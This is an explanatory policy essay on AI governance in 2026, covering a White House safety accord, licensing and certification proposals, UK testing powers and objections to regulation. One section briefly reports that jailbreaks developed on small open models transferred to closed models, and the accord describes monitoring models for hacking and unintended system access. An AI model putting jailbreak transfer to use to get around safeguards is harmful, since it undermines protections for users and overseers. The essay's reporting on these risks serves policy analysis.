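### Four promises and two deadlines

The White House then took a gentler approach. On 29 September the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four commitments are internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The first is the most specific. The controls must monitor models during training and use, especially for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons, and keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.

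The chief executives of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so it may accept one kind of public scrutiny and not another. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could cause legal trouble. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed competition lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

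The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls. CNA reports that they will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

These steps come in an odd order, because the companies will hire auditors up to a month before they have standards to audit against, and a board committee could be reviewing compliance with rules that are only days old. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could easily check different things. Even so, having dates makes the promises easier to check, and by February anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name.

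### Self-regulation or licensing?

The Cato Institute, which generally favours free markets, sees the accord as flexible self-regulation that is partly enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking its promises. Companies can pick their auditors without waiting for the government to license any. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed it.

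But it's hard to catch a company breaking a promise to have "robust" controls, and Cato itself asks who would decide what is robust. No one knows whether a clean audit would protect a company from punishment, either. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, who would enforce the promises, is also one of the four leaders of the president's new AI task force, so he works closely with the White House that negotiated them.

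Adam Conner reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner argues that the government now sets the standard for powerful models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public may have them, all without a law from Congress. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own.

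The Center for American Progress is on the American left, but this reading has support elsewhere. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also told reporters that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* recalls that Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, predicted such a regime when the president signed the order.

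Both readings are partly right, because they describe different arrangements. The accord covers how six companies organise their safety work, and the trade commission has not yet had to enforce it. The June framework covers when a model is released, and the government has shown that it can stop a release. Every developer that considered volunteering a model in August knew what had happened to Anthropic in June, so high participation would be poor evidence that companies value the testing.

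A statute could limit the government as well as the companies. Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before officials shut down a widely used model. Two committees in each chamber would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless there was new evidence. The department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, so the expiry date wouldn't have helped the company, but the written finding might have, because officials would have had to explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models that could do the same thing. Conner would add court review. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight in a civilian agency and require outside evaluation.

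### Legal protection for companies that accept certification

Some proposals offer developers a reward for taking part instead of threatening them with penalties. In 2025 Dean Ball suggested that private organisations, licensed and supervised by government, should certify developers that choose to apply. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. If a certifier overlooked bad practice, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, offered certified companies a similar advantage in court.

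Protecting certified companies from lawsuits gives them a reason to let outsiders see their test results, which a free test does not. But the protection is worth most to the most dangerous company. Suppose certification costs $10 million a year. A developer with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $5 billion court judgment saves $50 million a year on average by being certified, so it applies. A careful rival with a 0.1 per cent chance would save only $5 million, so it doesn't. The scheme therefore reaches the companies that need it most, provided certifiers are strict. Lenient certifiers would remove those companies' fear of lawsuits and leave injured people without compensation.

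Whether the bargain is a good one therefore depends on the quality of the certifiers. According to Crowell & Moring, laws that California adopted in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed making the service compulsory. In their "regulatory markets", the government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and license private regulators that compete to find the best way to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, whereas Ball's certifiers have to attract volunteers. The developers' fees would pay for testing that a public institute can't afford.

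The competition helps only if the government can tell a good regulator from a lax one. For frequent harms, it can count accidents among each regulator's clients. If a type of catastrophe has never happened, there are no accidents to count, and developers would prefer the regulator that requires the least of them. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the financial crisis of 2008, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings and many top-rated securities failed.

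Because there are few frontier developers, private regulators would depend heavily on each client. If three regulators shared six developers equally, each would lose half its income when one client left. A public institute could check the regulators' work by testing a sample of models itself, but this would probably require more public expertise than supporters of private regulation might hope.

### A small open model beside each large one

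Shriyash Upadhyay and colleagues proposed in 2025 that large AI companies should have to publish a small version of each of their biggest models. The company would train the small model in a similar way to the large one, and partly on the large one's output. Anybody could download the small model, so academics could look inside it, try out safety methods and report what they found, while the company kept its main product private. The cost would be low because the company would reuse its data and equipment.

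The state mostly supplies developers, and this duty would have developers supply something useful in return. It would also complement grants, because researchers with free computing time on Isambard-AI have to train their own models from scratch or use whatever companies choose to release, which may not resemble the leading closed models.

However, the small model has to resemble the large one to be informative, and the resemblance also helps attackers. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that jailbreaks developed on small open models also worked on several companies' closed models. The jailbreaks worked especially well on OpenAI's models, possibly because one of the small models was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Rivals could also study the small model for clues about how its maker trains models.

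If a small model poorly resembles the frontier model, results from it may not carry over. The training method that worked on the Bristol researchers' small models, for instance, did little for OpenAI's more capable one. A small model may also lack some dangerous abilities, so the duty would help research on training methods more than testing of what a frontier model can do.

### A British power to test

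Britain's agreements with AI companies are voluntary. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make them binding. By September 2026 it hadn't introduced an AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said binding rules were possible if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports.

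The changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Narayan announced in October contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers, said Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. Ministers were still only considering compulsory incident reporting, and Polo added that it might apply to the hospitals or power companies that suffer an attack rather than the company whose model carried it out, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

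A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel goes much further. It would ban the development of superintelligence, defined by a system's capacity to undermine the authorities and seriously damage national security. The government does not back the bill, and Mondaq expected it to make little progress after its second reading, due on 13 November. As reported in the autumn, neither bill would give AISI a right to test models.

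With a legal right to test models, AISI could have demanded Mythos 5.1 in September, when Anthropic gave nobody outside the United States access to the model. AISI could also publish an unwelcome result without fearing that it would lose access to later models. But Parliament can effectively bind an American company only in its dealings with Britain. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, though a company might respond by launching there late or not at all. And if the US government ordered a company not to share a model, as it informally asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do that month, the company would almost certainly obey. A testing power would therefore give AISI more leverage over companies but do little to overcome US government restrictions.

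### The case against obligations

Governments can easily write rules before the science can support them. Semafor compares today's AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation. On this view, the American framework is secret partly because it doesn't contain much yet, and no agency could honestly certify a model as safe.

The Fable 5 episode supports part of this argument. When the government acted, there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. It is awkward,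 though, that the company under investigation is helping to write the scale.

Test scores are an equally shaky basis for legal duties because they depend heavily on the tester's budget. The EU has already had to postpone duties because its standards were late. A badly chosen minimum standard can also make products less safe.

Aviation history suggests a compromise, though. The American Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the government to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents when aeroplanes were still very dangerous. A duty to report an accident, or to let investigators in, doesn't require anyone to know what a safe aircraft looks like, and the investigations helped engineers find out. The same is true of AI incidents. But as Semafor acknowledges, the comparison is limited because someone who fears an AI catastrophe can't accept learning from the worst accidents.

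Small companies have a different complaint. Most had no part in the talks that produced the accord or the June framework, though both may shape the rules they eventually face. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the June framework. Some people think this removes obstacles for their makers and helps them catch up, while others worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". So a voluntary scheme can also favour large companies. Limiting compulsory duties to the largest developers would spare smaller ones the cost of compliance, but it wouldn't give them a say in the rules.

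Probably the most serious objection to tying public help to punishment is that companies may stop cooperating. The Atlantic Council warns that they may share less with CAISSI if what they disclose can trigger enforcement. It wants thresholds for review that don't depend on what companies volunteer, but it would also let the Commerce Department restrict a model only if CAISSI had made a written finding. Companies would then be confiding in the same staff whose reports could get their products taken off the market.

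American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots can be frank with NASA because it has no say over their licences. A testing institute could receive similar reports from AI developers, while a separate regulator handled penalties. AISI would suit this role fairly well because it has no powers over companies. CAISI would have been a better candidate before the plan to move its senior officials to the White House.
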